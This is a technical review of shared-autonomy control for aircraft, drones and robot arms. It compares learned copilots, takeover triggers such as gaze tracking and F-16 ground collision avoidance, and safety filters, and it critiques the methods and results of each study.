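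The copilot picks a single action whose consequences it has estimated, without averaging. It would therefore fly straight at the tower only if the network badly overrated that action, or if α were so high that nearly every action passed. However, this method requires a fixed set of actions, whereas a stick gives continuous input.

Counting matching parts is also a crude measure of closeness. At α = 0.8, the bar is 2, and "right + engine", "left" and "nothing" all tie with one match each, though they are hardly equivalent to a pilot who wants to go right.

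α is a fraction of the gap between the best and worst actions at that moment, however large or small the gap is, so it is not a safety margin. High above the ground, all six actions might be worth between 99 and 100, yet any α below 1 blocks the worst of them. Near the ground, the best action might be worth 100 and a certain crash −100. At α = 0.6, the pilot can then take any action worth −20 or more, which may include some that are quite likely to end in a crash.

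### From simulated pilots to a real drone

Reddy and colleagues began with Lunar Lander, a two-dimensional video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The copilot was not given the flags' position. The researchers made simulated pilots to run thousands of landings, altering the actions of a well-trained one. The "laggy" pilot repeated its previous action 85% of the time, and the "noisy" pilot took a random action 30% of the time.

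With the copilot's help, the laggy pilot's success rate rose from 15.0% to 28.7%, and its crash rate fell from 75.0% to 18.6%. The noisy pilot's success rate rose from 15% to 24%, and its crash rate fell from 70% to 16%. The copilot thus reduced crashes much more than it increased successes. Both assisted pilots still succeeded far less often than an unimpaired pilot flying alone, which succeeded 72% of the time.

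In another test, the copilot also had the list of possible landing sites and a model of the pilot. Inferring the goal from these helped the laggy pilot more than feeding the pilot's raw inputs to the network. If a designer knows the possible goals and has a fair model of the pilot, it makes sense to use them.

Twelve people then played the game, attempting 30 landings alone and 30 with the copilot. The researchers made the spacecraft's legs tougher because the normal game was too hard for people, and they set α to 0.6. When the player pressed nothing, α dropped to 0 and the copilot flew. Players could press an extra key to ask for no action, which avoids the centred-stick problem in SAPS.

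Every player landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the copilot than alone. Players using the copilot also landed more often than the copilot did by itself, but they crashed more often too, and both differences were significant for every player. In the simulated tests, the copilot alone had landed successfully in only 2.6% of flights and crashed in 15.6%. Most of its flights ended in neither, as one would expect of a controller that has not been told where to land. The pilot supplied the destination, and flying toward it brought a risk of crashing. Someone who judged the system only by its crash rate would therefore wrongly conclude that it worked better without the pilot.

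Players said the copilot was good at preventing crashes but somewhat inconsistent. They also found it too aggressive in steadying the spacecraft, which slowed the descent.

Four people also flew a real quadrotor indoors. They had 30 seconds to land it on a pad with its camera pointing at a chosen object, such as a red chair. The copilot had the pad's position but no information about the object. A flight counted as a crash if the quadrotor landed off the pad or left the flight area. People succeeded more often and crashed less with the copilot's help than without it. As in the game, people flying with the copilot succeeded more often than the copilot alone, but also crashed more often.

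This experiment did not really test the threshold. While a person pressed a key, α was 1 and the drone followed their input exactly. The rest of the time, α was 0 and the copilot flew. People turned the camera towards the object and then let go. The result supports taking turns as a sensible way to divide the work between the person and the copilot, but it provides no evidence about intermediate values of α on a real aircraft. Researchers have since tested learned copilots on drone landing and inspection tasks.

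### Training with one pilot and flying with another

A copilot learns what inputs mean from the pilot it trains with. To see how much this matters, Reddy and colleagues trained copilots with different simulated pilots and then swapped the pilots. One, the "sensor" pilot, fired the side thruster towards the landing site and ignored gravity. The table gives success rates over 100 landings, in per cent.

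| Copilot trained with | Flown with no input | Flown with sensor pilot | Flown with laggy pilot | Flown with noisy pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No input | 2 | 2 | 29 | 4 |
| Sensor pilot | 18 | 46 | 31 | 23 |
| Laggy pilot | 0 | 0 | 31 | 23 |
| Noisy pilot | 10 | 10 | 38 | 21 |

The laggy pilot did about equally well with any copilot, as the success rates differed by only a few points, which means little over 100 landings. The sensor pilot succeeded 46% of the time with its own copilot and never with the one trained on the laggy pilot. A copilot can learn to follow the laggy pilot's inputs because they are mostly sound commands that arrive late. The sensor pilot's inputs only point at the landing site, and the craft would fall if the copilot followed them literally.

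Real pilots also vary in this way. One may use the stick to specify exactly what the aircraft should do, while another may just push the stick towards their destination. A copilot trained on the first kind of pilot could misinterpret the second.

### Adding the smallest correction

Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, built a copilot for continuous controls, which suits a stick better than a menu does. It reads the pilot's command and adds a correction, called a residual:

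$$u = u_{\text{pilot}} + r$$

The network learns the correction to the pilot's command directly, so unlike a blend, it needs no separate machine command. Training scores the combined command that the vehicle received. If the pilot rolls right to go around the tower, the copilot can learn to leave the command alone or to sharpen the turn.

Training looks for the smallest average correction that still achieves a set standard:

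$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}] \ge d$$

The reward covers only what every task has in common, mainly not crashing and not flying out of bounds. The pilot chooses the destination. The amount of help depends on $d$, the required average reward over many training flights, which the designer sets before training. A higher $d$ generally requires larger corrections. Unlike α, $d$ cannot be adjusted in flight, and because it applies to an average, it does not guarantee that any single flight will meet the requirement.

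The copilot needed 100 million training steps, far more than any person could fly. Schaff and Walter therefore recorded novices, 9 on Lunar Lander and 14 on a simulated quadrotor, and trained a network to imitate each one. These cloned pilots flew badly, crashing 99.6% of the time on Lunar Lander, but they made the kinds of mistakes people make, and the copilot learned by flying with them.

The quadrotor task was to reach a floating target. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of 1,000 flights that succeeded, then the percentage that crashed.

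| Copilot trained with | Flown with laggy pilot | Flown with noisy pilot | Flown with cloned pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copilot | 67.6 / 23.4 | 77.2 / 21.2 | 1.8 / 90.0 |
| Laggy pilot | 6.0 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 7.5 | 0.5 / 18.3 |
| Noisy pilot | 70.0 / 20.2 | 91.7 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 75.8 |
| Cloned pilots | 68.6 / 20.0 | 86.8 / 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.1 |

The copilot trained with the laggy pilot nearly eliminated that pilot's crashes, but it also cut the pilot's success rate from 67.6% to 6.0%, so crash rate alone would be a misleading measure of this copilot. It held the drone so steady that the pilot could hardly go anywhere. The penalty on large corrections is supposed to prevent this, but it failed here.

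The choice of training pilot mattered most for the cloned pilot, which crashed in 75.8% of flights with the copilot trained on random errors and in 0.1% with the copilot trained on human-like errors. Even with the latter copilot, it almost never reached the target.

Sixteen people flew Lunar Lander with the copilot trained on the cloned pilots and averaged 90% success, much better than the clones did. The same copilot also helped them fly to a point in the air, a task it had not been trained on. Another 16 people flew the simulated quadrotor. Eleven of them crashed significantly less with help, but only seven succeeded significantly more often. The copilot often steadied the drone by overriding their commands, and more flights ran out of time. The same thing happened to a greater degree with the laggy pilot. The study was done only in simulation, so it gives little evidence of how the corrections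 would work on a real drone in wind.

### Pulling the command towards expert examples

A copilot that trains with a simulated pilot can learn the wrong habits, so Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained theirs without a pilot in *To the Noise and Back*. Their copilot is a diffusion model, which generates commands by refining random noise in small steps, as the policy in *Assistron* does. It learned from an expert controller's commands in each situation, with the expert's goal deleted from the record.

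In flight, the copilot partly buries the pilot's command in noise and then cleans it up. After $k$ steps of added noise, the command is

$$\tilde u = \sqrt{w_k}\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \sqrt{1-w_k}\;\varepsilon$$

where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $w_k$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $k$ grows. At $w_k$ = 0.64, a full-right command of 1 becomes 0.8 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. The network then removes noise for $k$ steps, and each step moves the command towards something the expert might have done in that situation. A trace of the pilot's "right" survives the noise, so the result tends to be an expert-like command to the right.

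The amount of help depends on the forward diffusion ratio, which is $k$ divided by the total number of steps, 50. The pilot's command is unchanged at a ratio of 0 and almost entirely lost at 1. Yoneda and colleagues used 0.4 for Lunar Lander, where the laggy pilot's success rate rose from 21.3% to 75.0% and the noisy pilot's from 20.7% to 68.0%.

Success rose with the ratio up to a point and then fell. In a simpler test with a goal on each side, the simulated pilot always wanted the left one. When the ratio was near 1, the vehicle always flew smoothly to a goal, but about half the time it was the wrong one. An observer who didn't check which goal the pilot wanted could easily mistake this expert-like flying for help.

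The copilot helped people less than it helped the simulated pilots. Seventeen people landed successfully in 1.8% of attempts alone and 32.4% with the copilot. They still crashed in 61.2% of attempts with the copilot, compared with under 10% for the simulated pilots. In a test on a real robot arm, 14 people placed a ring on one of two posts. The copilot raised their success rate from 89% to 100% and reduced the number of steps they took by about a third.

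Training the copilot without a pilot avoids errors from a wrong pilot model, but it makes the copilot depend more on its examples. They must include whatever the pilot wants to do and the situations the pilot gets into. Yoneda and colleagues acknowledge that an expert's examples may miss some of those situations. They suggest this did little harm in their tests because each corrected command brings the vehicle back towards situations the expert has visited. This would not help a fighter pilot who deliberately flies outside the examples, and the copilot would probably pull the pilot's command back towards normal flying.

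Diffusion is also slow, because the network has to run many times for each command. *FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network, called a consistency model, to turn a noisy command into a clean one in a single run. On Lunar Lander it took about 1 to 2 milliseconds per command, compared with 10 to 19 for diffusion. The game runs at 50 steps a second, which allows 20 milliseconds per command, so diffusion only just fits.

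The faster copilot adds no noise. It treats the pilot's command as an expert command that is already noisy. The designer chooses how much noise to assume, and assuming more leads to more correction. Diffusion adds random noise as it runs, which can push a command that was slightly to the right over to the left. The faster copilot avoids this by making a single jump, so in principle a pilot who leans right round the tower gets a proper right turn. Sun and colleagues prove that the result is the nearest expert action, but their proof applies to an idealised model, which a trained network only approximates.

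Treating pilot error as noise works when the errors are scattered around the right command. The noisy pilot succeeded in 85.0% of landings with the new copilot and 55.7% with diffusion. The "slow" pilot, which always gave the right command at about half strength, succeeded in 80.3% with the new copilot and 92.7% with diffusion. This may be because the method assumes scattered errors, while the slow pilot's commands were always too weak. However, in a simulated peg-insertion task, the new copilot helped the slow pilot more than diffusion did.

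One simulated task was to plug in a charger with half a millimetre of clearance. Without a copilot, the simulated pilots succeeded in 17% to 32% of attempts. They never succeeded with the diffusion copilot, under any of the ten noise schedules the researchers tried. The consistency model raised every pilot's success rate, by 7 to 38 percentage points. On a real arm, ten people inserted pegs while watching through a side camera, and their success rate rose from 66.7% to 83.3%.

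Both methods keep the amount of help fixed throughout a task. Sun and colleagues suggest that a better copilot would evaluate each command and correct a competent pilot less. One later design applies diffusion only at selected moments, so the designer must choose what triggers it.

### Modelling the pilot from five minutes of data

Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) returned to residual copilots in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* and tried to get a better pilot model from less data. They recorded under five minutes of a person controlling a real robot arm. In simulation, their nearest-neighbour pilot model looks for recorded moments that resemble the present one and replays a short run of the commands the person gave next. It can only repeat what the person did, apart from some random disturbance that the researchers add for variety. The copilot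 trains with this model in simulation and then helps people control the real arm.

A fixed scale limits the size of each correction, and a penalty in training discourages large ones. *Stiffness Copilot* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) restricts the learned policy further. The operator alone commands the arm's position, and the policy sets only how stiffly the arm holds it.

Sha and colleagues scored simulated tasks from 0 to 1 by how close the arm came to finishing. When threading a nut onto a bolt, the nearest-neighbour pilot scored 0.16 alone and 0.81 with the copilot. They also cloned a pilot with a neural network, as Schaff and Walter had done, from a similarly small amount of data. A copilot trained with that clone lowered pilots' scores, so cloning evidently needs more than five minutes of data. With this copilot, no pilot scored above 0.02 at nut threading, and scores at peg insertion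 fell from 0.71 or more to 0.46 or less.

The better copilot also lost much of its benefit when the pilot changed. With the cloned pilot, it raised the nut-threading score only from 0.03 to 0.21. Scores were higher with the expert, laggy and noisy pilots, at 0.65 to 0.74, but that comparison is biased in the copilot's favor because all three had in effect already learned to move in a way that suited it. The researchers had trained the expert pilot on movements made with this copilot's help, then derived the laggy and noisy pilots from the expert.

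Using the real arm, twelve novices meshed gears and inserted pegs, and four experienced operators threaded nuts. With the copilot, success rates rose on all three tasks, by up to 30% for nut threading, and participants reported less workload. Unlike the players in the Lunar Lander studies with hidden copilots, they were told before each trial whether the copilot was on. They were also instructed to make coarse movements and leave the fine alignment to it. Their more favorable ratings could partly reflect what they expected.

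In those instructions, people were also told to steer differently when they had help, but the training method assumes that help does not change how they steer. Sha and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest updating the pilot model as people adapt, much as Oh and colleagues collected new runs with each trained network.

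## What should trigger a takeover by the learned controller?

A copilot that corrects every command will also change commands that were fine. A takeover design instead lets the pilot fly alone (λ = 0) until a trigger gives the machine full authority (λ = 1). The trigger may take control from a pilot who was doing nothing wrong (a false alarm) or fail to take it from one who needed help (a missed danger). Adjusting its threshold usually makes one error less common and the other more common, so the choice of what the trigger measures matters a lot.

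| What triggers the takeover | How early it fires | Likely false alarm | Likely missed danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot looks in the wrong place | Possibly before any bad command | The pilot is looking at something the machine ignores | The pilot looks at the right thing and steers badly |
| The machine's command has a higher expected value | At the first command that scores worse | A harmless command scores slightly worse | The command suits some goal, but not the pilot's |
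| The aircraft is about to hit the ground | At the last moment | The terrain map shows a hill that isn't there | The obstacle is missing from the map |
| The pilot asks for help | Whenever the pilot chooses | The pilot misjudges the situation | The pilot is unconscious or disoriented |
| A remote pilot's command is late | When more waiting looks too risky | The command arrives a moment later | The other aircraft turns unexpectedly |

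### Rapid switching

Suppose the learned controller takes over when a measure of risk rises above 100 and returns control when it falls below 100. Noisy readings of 98, 103, 97 and 104 would make control change hands three times, perhaps within a tenth of a second. If the pilot is rolling right to avoid a tower and the controller is rolling left, switching this fast has much the same effect as averaging their commands, and the aircraft flies nearly straight at the tower.

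Switching can also happen without noise. The machine takes over and removes the danger, the measure falls, and the pilot regains control and recreates the danger.

One remedy is hysteresis, which uses separate thresholds for taking control and returning it. If the machine takes over above 110 and returns control below 80, the four earlier readings cause no switch. However, the machine keeps control for longer than the original threshold would require.

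The other remedy is a minimum dwell time, a period after each switch during which no further switch can happen. For software that decides 50 times a second, a one-second dwell time cuts the maximum from 50 switches a second to one. But if the dwell time also applies after control returns to the pilot, it could stop the machine from taking over when danger returns. It is safer to apply it only after the machine takes over, so that the machine must fly for at least a second but can take over from the pilot at any time.

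Fast switching between two controllers can also make a system unstable, even if each controller alone would keep it stable. A long enough dwell time prevents this, but the mathematical guarantee requires a known model of both controllers, which is not readily available when one of them is a human pilot.

### Watching where the pilot looks

A pilot who hasn't noticed an obstacle may be looking elsewhere well before steering into it. *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (Yin, Chahine and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea in Air-Guardian, a system developed at MIT. The guardian is a learned controller that flies from images. The team trained one version on two hours of expert flying in a fixed-wing simulator and another on about 100 demonstrations with a real drone.

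An eye tracker measures the pilot's gaze. The network has no gaze, so an algorithm called VisualBackProp works backwards from its output to estimate how much each pixel influenced the command. The result is a saliency map, an image in which the influential pixels are bright. Software then reduces the map to one point, its weighted centre:

$$d = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of pixel $i$ and $w_i$ is its brightness in the map. The software sets a switch $I$ to 1 if the distance between the guardian's centre and the pilot's exceeds a threshold, and to 0 otherwise.

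An optimisation then chooses the commands $u$ for the next few moments. Yin and colleagues call it a quadratic program, which implies squared distances:

$$\min_u \sum_k \lVert u_k - u_{\text{pilot},k}\rVert^2_{Q_h} + I\,\lVert u_k - u_{\text{guardian},k}\rVert^2_{Q_G}$$

The solution must also satisfy the aircraft's dynamics and stay within a safe set. When $I$ is 0, the best solution is the pilot's own command, unless a limit rules it out. When $I$ is 1, the solution on a single axis is a blend with λ = $Q_G/(Q_h+Q_G)$, so weights of 1 for the pilot and 9 for the guardian give λ = 0.9. In the simulator study, the guardian had full control whenever it was active, so its interventions were takeovers rather than blends.

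The inequality in the paper's equation for $I$ is reversed. As printed, the equation has the guardian take over when the two centres are close together. The text describes the opposite, so this is presumably a misprint, but a programmer who copied the equation would build a system that interrupts attentive pilots and leaves distracted ones in control.

Six people without training in the task flew the simulated aircraft through a canyon, 10 rounds with the guardian and 10 without. Collisions fell from 46% to 23% with the guardian. Yin and colleagues chose untrained people because the guardian was no better than a professional pilot. They compared flying with the guardian only to flying without it, so we can't tell how much the attention trigger contributed. Handing control to the guardian at random moments might also have reduced collisions.

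In the drone study, six people each made 16 flights towards a red camping chair, half of them with the guardian. The average maximum deviation from a straight line fell from 1.03 to 0.86, and the average maximum speed fell from 1.56 to 1.10. The statistical evidence is much stronger for the drop in speed, but that drop may only mean that the guardian flew more slowly than people did. For some of the drone tests, the team replaced the pilot's gaze with the saliency map of a network trained to imitate one pilot, which can't show whether a real person has become distracted.

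A pilot may look elsewhere for good reason, such as to check the fuel or to watch another aircraft that the guardian has failed to detect. In the second case, the trigger gives control to the guardian even though only the pilot has seen the danger.

Reducing a map to its centre also causes problems. If the guardian responds equally to a waypoint on the left of the image and a rock on the right, the centre falls on the empty space between them. A pilot looking at that empty space would match the guardian perfectly, while one watching the rock might trigger a takeover. Yin and colleagues partly avoided this by choosing a type of network whose saliency concentrates on the goal. They note that other networks would need more features than the distance between centres.

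A pilot can also look at the right spot and still steer badly. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't fully guarantee safety if the guardian doesn't check the pilot's commands when its attention matches the pilot's. They suggest adding safety constraints to the optimisation, which would require a network to infer them from the image.

The safety proof in their appendix assumes that the guardian's own commands always keep the aircraft safe. It also treats saliency as the rate at which a command changes with the image, and wrongly infers that similar rates mean similar commands. A pilot who always rolled 10 degrees per second further right than the guardian would react to changes in the image in exactly the same way, but would fly a different path.

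The published rule uses the same threshold in both directions. People move their eyes several times a second, so a gaze-based trigger especially needs hysteresis or a dwell time.

### Comparing the two commands across every goal

A more direct rule is for the machine to take over when its command is better than the pilot's. But which command is better depends on the pilot's goal, which the machine isn't given. Copilots that correct every command have the same problem. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (interventional diffusion assistance), McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) let the copilot take over only if its command is better for every goal the pilot might have. Their copilot is the diffusion model of Yoneda and colleagues.

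The team first used reinforcement learning to train an expert that could see the goal. Its value function, $Q_g(s,a)$, works like the one in Reddy and colleagues' copilot, but gives a separate estimate for each goal $g$. At every time step, the software uses it to compare the copilot's action $a_c$ with the pilot's action $a_p$ for each of $n$ possible goals:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_g \operatorname{sign}\left[Q_g(s,a_c) - Q_g(s,a_p)\right]$$

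The copilot takes over only if $A = 1$. Suppose a spacecraft has ten possible landing sites. If the pilot's command would flip the spacecraft over, the copilot's command is better for all ten sites, so $A$ is 1 and the copilot acts. If the pilot steers left and the copilot's command is better for only seven sites, $A$ is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4 and the pilot keeps control. Hindsight optimisation would average over the ten sites, but under this rule the pilot keeps control if the copilot's command is worse for even one site.

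Eight people with no experience of the task each flew 90 landings in Lunar Lander under each of three conditions, without being told which was active. The figures are percentages of landings.

| Condition | Landed on target | Crashed | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 14.0 | 85.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Copilot always on | 68.2 | 3.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| IDA | 91.7 | 8.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

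The always-on copilot often kept people from landing at all, which almost never happened with IDA. People crashed more than twice as often with IDA as with the always-on copilot, but they rated IDA easier and more controllable. IDA intervened mostly at the start, when the game gives the spacecraft a random push, and just before touchdown.

The benefit of limiting intervention was even clearer with a simulated robot arm. A noisy simulated pilot reached 1.6 targets a minute alone, 3.3 with IDA, and none with the constant copilot, perhaps because the copilot could not infer the target's exact position.

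The rule ignores the size of each difference, so it can cause both unnecessary takeovers and missed ones. The copilot takes over if its command is very slightly better for every goal, even when nothing dangerous is happening, but not if the pilot's command is disastrous for 999 goals and slightly better for one. The list of goals therefore acts as a hidden threshold. A firefighting pilot who dives towards a hillside keeps control if the list includes dropping water there, and may lose it otherwise.

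Checking 1,000 goals took about 3 milliseconds, which is fast enough, but the value function may be inaccurate when a pilot is struggling. An expert rarely gets into the situations that a struggling pilot does, and McMahan and colleagues found that the expert's value estimates were poor in unfamiliar situations unless its training flights started from random states.

IDA provably does at least as well as a near-optimal pilot and, when the pilot is very bad, at least as well as the copilot. For most people, who are somewhere in between, the general bound allows a loss proportional to $(\gamma/(1-\gamma))^2$, where γ is the weight given to each step's reward relative to the previous step's. At γ = 0.99 this factor is 9,801, so the bound guarantees almost nothing unless takeovers are very rare or the pilot's and copilot's commands nearly agree.

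IDA also makes a new decision at every step, with no hysteresis. Its copilot starts from the pilot's command and corrects it only lightly, which probably makes the jumps smaller when control switches. A copilot that planned independently of the pilot's command would need more protection against these jumps.

### Waiting until a crash is almost certain

Hitting the ground is bad for nearly every goal, so a system can trigger a takeover to prevent it without a list of goals or a learned value function. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does this with a hand-designed system and no learned controller. Shapiro describes how it works in *Point of Recovery*, written for the US Air Force. The software predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash looks likely, it prompts the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the jet upright,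 climbs at 5 g and returns control.

The system's three requirements, in order of priority, are to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots fly low and dive at targets on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

To avoid interfering, the system has to wait longer than any pilot would willingly wait before recovering. Engineers measure this by available reaction time, which is how long the pilot could still wait before an immediate recovery would fail. A pilot who has waited too long to recover willingly almost certainly either hasn't noticed the ground or can't respond. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air Force Magazine that the system saved two pilots' lives within four months of entering service. In the first save, it pulled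 a jet out of a steep strafing attack split seconds before it would have hit the ground.

Such a late trigger works only because the escape is so violent. In a simple model with constant speed and wings already level, a jet diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses about 135 metres before levelling out with a 5 g pull-up, and about 510 metres with a 2 g pull-up. The jet is descending at 100 metres per second, so a system limited to 2 g must take over almost four seconds earlier. A pilot capable of pulling 5 g would still have plenty of time at that point, and would see the takeover as a false alarm. A learned controller with a gentle escape manoeuvre would have the same problem.

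This matters for light aircraft, whose autopilots generally command less than 2 g. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) examines how to adapt the system to these aircraft. The FAA sponsored the research but has not adopted it as policy. The study's early flight tests suggest that gentler manoeuvres may be enough if the software can choose among several escape paths, since turning away from a ridge can take less g than climbing over it.

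The proposed limits on false alarms depend on their cause. A nuisance activation happens when the system is working as designed but fires when it isn't needed. An erroneous activation comes from a fault, such as an error in the terrain map, and could fly a safe aircraft into danger. The proposed limit for nuisance activations is one per 1,000 flight hours in cruise over mountains, rising to one per 10 hours for continuous flight very close to mountainous terrain. For erroneous activations that create a risk of collision, the limits are one per 100,000 hours en route and one per 10,000 hours near airports.

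LeClair and colleagues' test campaign lasted 61.3 flight hours. Even with no nuisance activations, that is only enough to show with 95% confidence that they happen less than about once every 20 hours. LeClair and colleagues therefore say that proving lower rates requires large numbers of simulated flights. They also warn that pilots ignore or disable warning systems that give too many false alarms, so nuisance activations can eventually cause pilots to miss a real danger.

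The F-16 system has a much longer record. Testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure before the system entered service in 2014. AFRL credited it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots by July 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The totals presumably differ because they date from different times. They are strong evidence that the trigger works, but they come from the system's owner and maker, and they leave out needless activations and crashes the system failed to prevent.

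Several of the saved pilots had blacked out under high g. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science about two such cases, in which the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with it, so the takeover didn't block their input. Height matters less than the time left before impact. Shapiro describes a student whose jet was below 4,400 feet and less than four seconds from impact.

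### Letting the pilot press the button

An unconscious pilot needs an automatic trigger, but a pilot who is awake and has lost control of the aircraft can ask for help before the last second. Demir, Cilan and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for this purpose at Turkish Aerospace, using a simulation of the company's Hürjet jet trainer (*An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning*). The pilot decides that the aircraft is in trouble and starts the recovery. The controller then moves the ailerons and elevator, but not the rudder or throttle, until the wings and flight path are level.

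The reward gave a weight of 0.75 to levelling the flight path and 0.25 to levelling the wings. For each angle, the team divided the error by a scale factor to get $e$ and scored it as

$$1 - \frac{e}{1+e}$$

so the score rises most steeply close to the target. With this reward alone, the controls oscillated. The team added penalties for rapid control movements, but found that if these were too heavy the controller did nothing at all.

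The next version often exposed the pilot to negative g, the force that lifts a pilot out of the seat when the nose drops sharply. The team therefore ended any training flight that went below −2 g. The controller learned to roll a climbing aircraft upside down, pull the nose towards the ground, and then roll upright. Pulling while upside down pressed the pilot into the seat.

In one example, the jet started with its flight path 45 degrees above the horizon and a bank of 100 degrees. The learned controller levelled the wings in about 6 seconds and the flight path in about 8. A conventional controller took about 8 seconds to level the wings and never fully levelled the flight path. In another example, starting with the flight path 60 degrees above the horizon and a bank of 30 degrees, the learned controller levelled the wings in 8 seconds and the conventional one in 12.

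Company experts preferred the learned controller, but Demir and colleagues report no overall success rate, and both of their measured examples start with the nose up. When the nose is down, the main danger is hitting the ground, but none of the reward terms they list accounts for lost height.

A trigger operated by the pilot can't start a takeover against the pilot's wishes or switch back and forth by itself. But it fails when the pilot can't press the button or doesn't realise that anything is wrong, as in cloud, where a pilot can be steeply banked and feel level. It could complement an automatic trigger, but not replace one. A pilot who asks for help and is surprised when the aircraft immediately rolls upside down might well try to stop the recovery, unless training has made the manoeuvre familiar.

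### Deciding how long to wait for a remote pilot

When a drone's link to its pilot is slow, the onboard system may have to take over because a command is missing rather than bad. In Tabassum and Bai's scheme, which has no learned controller, the takeover depends on how long the drone can safely wait.

They calculated this in advance with a Markov decision process, a model in which software chooses an action at each step and chance affects what happens next. The drone can wait or evade, and the other aircraft may turn, climb or change speed at random. Evading earns nothing. Each second of waiting earns

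$$1 - \min\left(\frac{1220}{h},\ \frac{122}{v}\right)$$

where $h$ is the predicted horizontal miss distance and $v$ the vertical separation, both in metres. If the other aircraft will pass 2,440 metres to the side at almost the same height, waiting earns 0.5. If it will pass 610 metres to the side and 61 metres above, waiting costs 1. Waiting is penalised only when the aircraft are too close in both directions at once.

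The software uses the solution to build a map of safe waiting times. Most are between 5 and 10 seconds, with shorter times for head-on encounters than for overtaking. In flight, the drone keeps its course as long as the map allows at least 4 seconds and no loss of safe separation is expected. Otherwise the onboard system takes over. The simulated delay averaged about 5 seconds, so the drone will sometimes wait for a command that arrives too late. The separation check is meant to catch those cases.

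If a late command is still safe, the drone follows it. If not, the software looks for a safe manoeuvre in the direction the pilot chose, then for one in the same plane (horizontal or vertical), and finally for any safe manoeuvre. In the simulations, 84% of these substitutes kept the pilot's direction. Tabassum and Bai call this blending, though the software doesn't average any commands. A late "go right" becomes a sharper right turn, which avoids the tower problem.

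When the delay varied, waiting for the pilot's command cut the onboard system's takeovers due to a missing command by 88%. It also reduced switching. In one example encounter, the onboard system took over twice without the waiting scheme. With the scheme, the drone waited for the pilot's command and flew a modified version of it.

The effect on safety was mixed. Fewer encounters involved a loss of safe separation, but the share of sampled moments in which the aircraft were too close rose by about 19%. Tabassum and Bai divide that share by the total hours simulated and rate the resulting risk as "remote" under FAA definitions. The division makes the risk look smaller the longer the simulation runs, so only the comparison between schemes is informative.

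## Can a system block only the dangerous part of a pilot's command?

A partial veto blocks or changes only the dangerous part of a pilot's command, whereas a takeover discards the whole command. For example, if a pilot flying just above a minimum altitude rolls right and pushes the nose down, a partial veto blocks or changes the dangerous push but lets the roll through. Engineers call a module that makes partial vetoes a safety filter, and the command it substitutes is usually close to the pilot's.

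The simplest safety filter is a clamp. If the limit is 4 g and the pilot asks for 6 g, the aircraft receives 4 g. This works because load factor follows the command almost at once. Altitude responds much more slowly. A clamp that waited until a diving jet reached its minimum altitude would act too late, so a filter for altitude has to predict the jet's path.

### When a state counts as safe

An aircraft can be within all its limits but no longer able to avoid breaking one. At 400 metres above its minimum altitude, the diving jet in the earlier ground-collision example can still recover if it pulls 5 g, but not if it pulls 2 g, because it would lose about 510 metres during the 2 g recovery.

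So whether a state is safe depends on what the aircraft would do next. One practical definition settles this by fixing the escape in advance: a state is safe if a backup controller, started now, would keep every limit. The backup controller flies a set manoeuvre, such as a level turn for a jet or a stop and hover for a drone. Software simulates this manoeuvre from the current state and records

$$h = \min\left\{\min_{0 \le t \le T} m(t),\; m_{\text{end}}\right\}$$

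Here $m(t)$ is the margin to the nearest limit $t$ seconds into the simulated manoeuvre, and $T$ is the length of the simulation. The term $m_{\text{end}}$ is non-negative only if the manoeuvre ends in a condition that the backup controller can hold indefinitely. Without this term, a 20-second simulation would not show whether a limit is exceeded after 20 seconds.

The safe set consists of all states where $h$ is at least zero. As with takeovers, a gentler escape manoeuvre requires the system to step in earlier, because it makes the safe set smaller. Using the best possible escape in every situation would give the largest possible safe set, but the computation needed to find that set exactly grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the aircraft.

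### The safe command nearest to the pilot's

A control barrier function is a function $h$ that is non-negative in the safe region, together with a condition on how fast it may fall:

$$\dot h \ge -a\,h$$

where $\dot h$ is its rate of change and $a$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, $h$ is zero and may not fall at all.

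In a simple case, the pilot commands the descent rate directly, $h$ is the height above the minimum altitude, and $a$ is 0.2 per second. The condition then allows a descent of up to 20 metres per second at 100 metres and up to 10 at 50 metres. A pilot who asks for 15 gets 15 at 100 metres but only 10 at 50 metres. If the pilot keeps asking for 15, the aircraft approaches the minimum ever more slowly and never crosses it.

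The usual filter looks for the permitted command closest to the pilot's:

$$\min_u\ \lVert u - u_{\text{pilot}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -a\,h(x)$$

In this example the condition applies only to the descent, so the filter leaves the pilot's roll command unchanged. The filter also has no destination of its own, so it doesn't pull the pilot towards a planned route on the left of the tower when the pilot can safely pass on the right.

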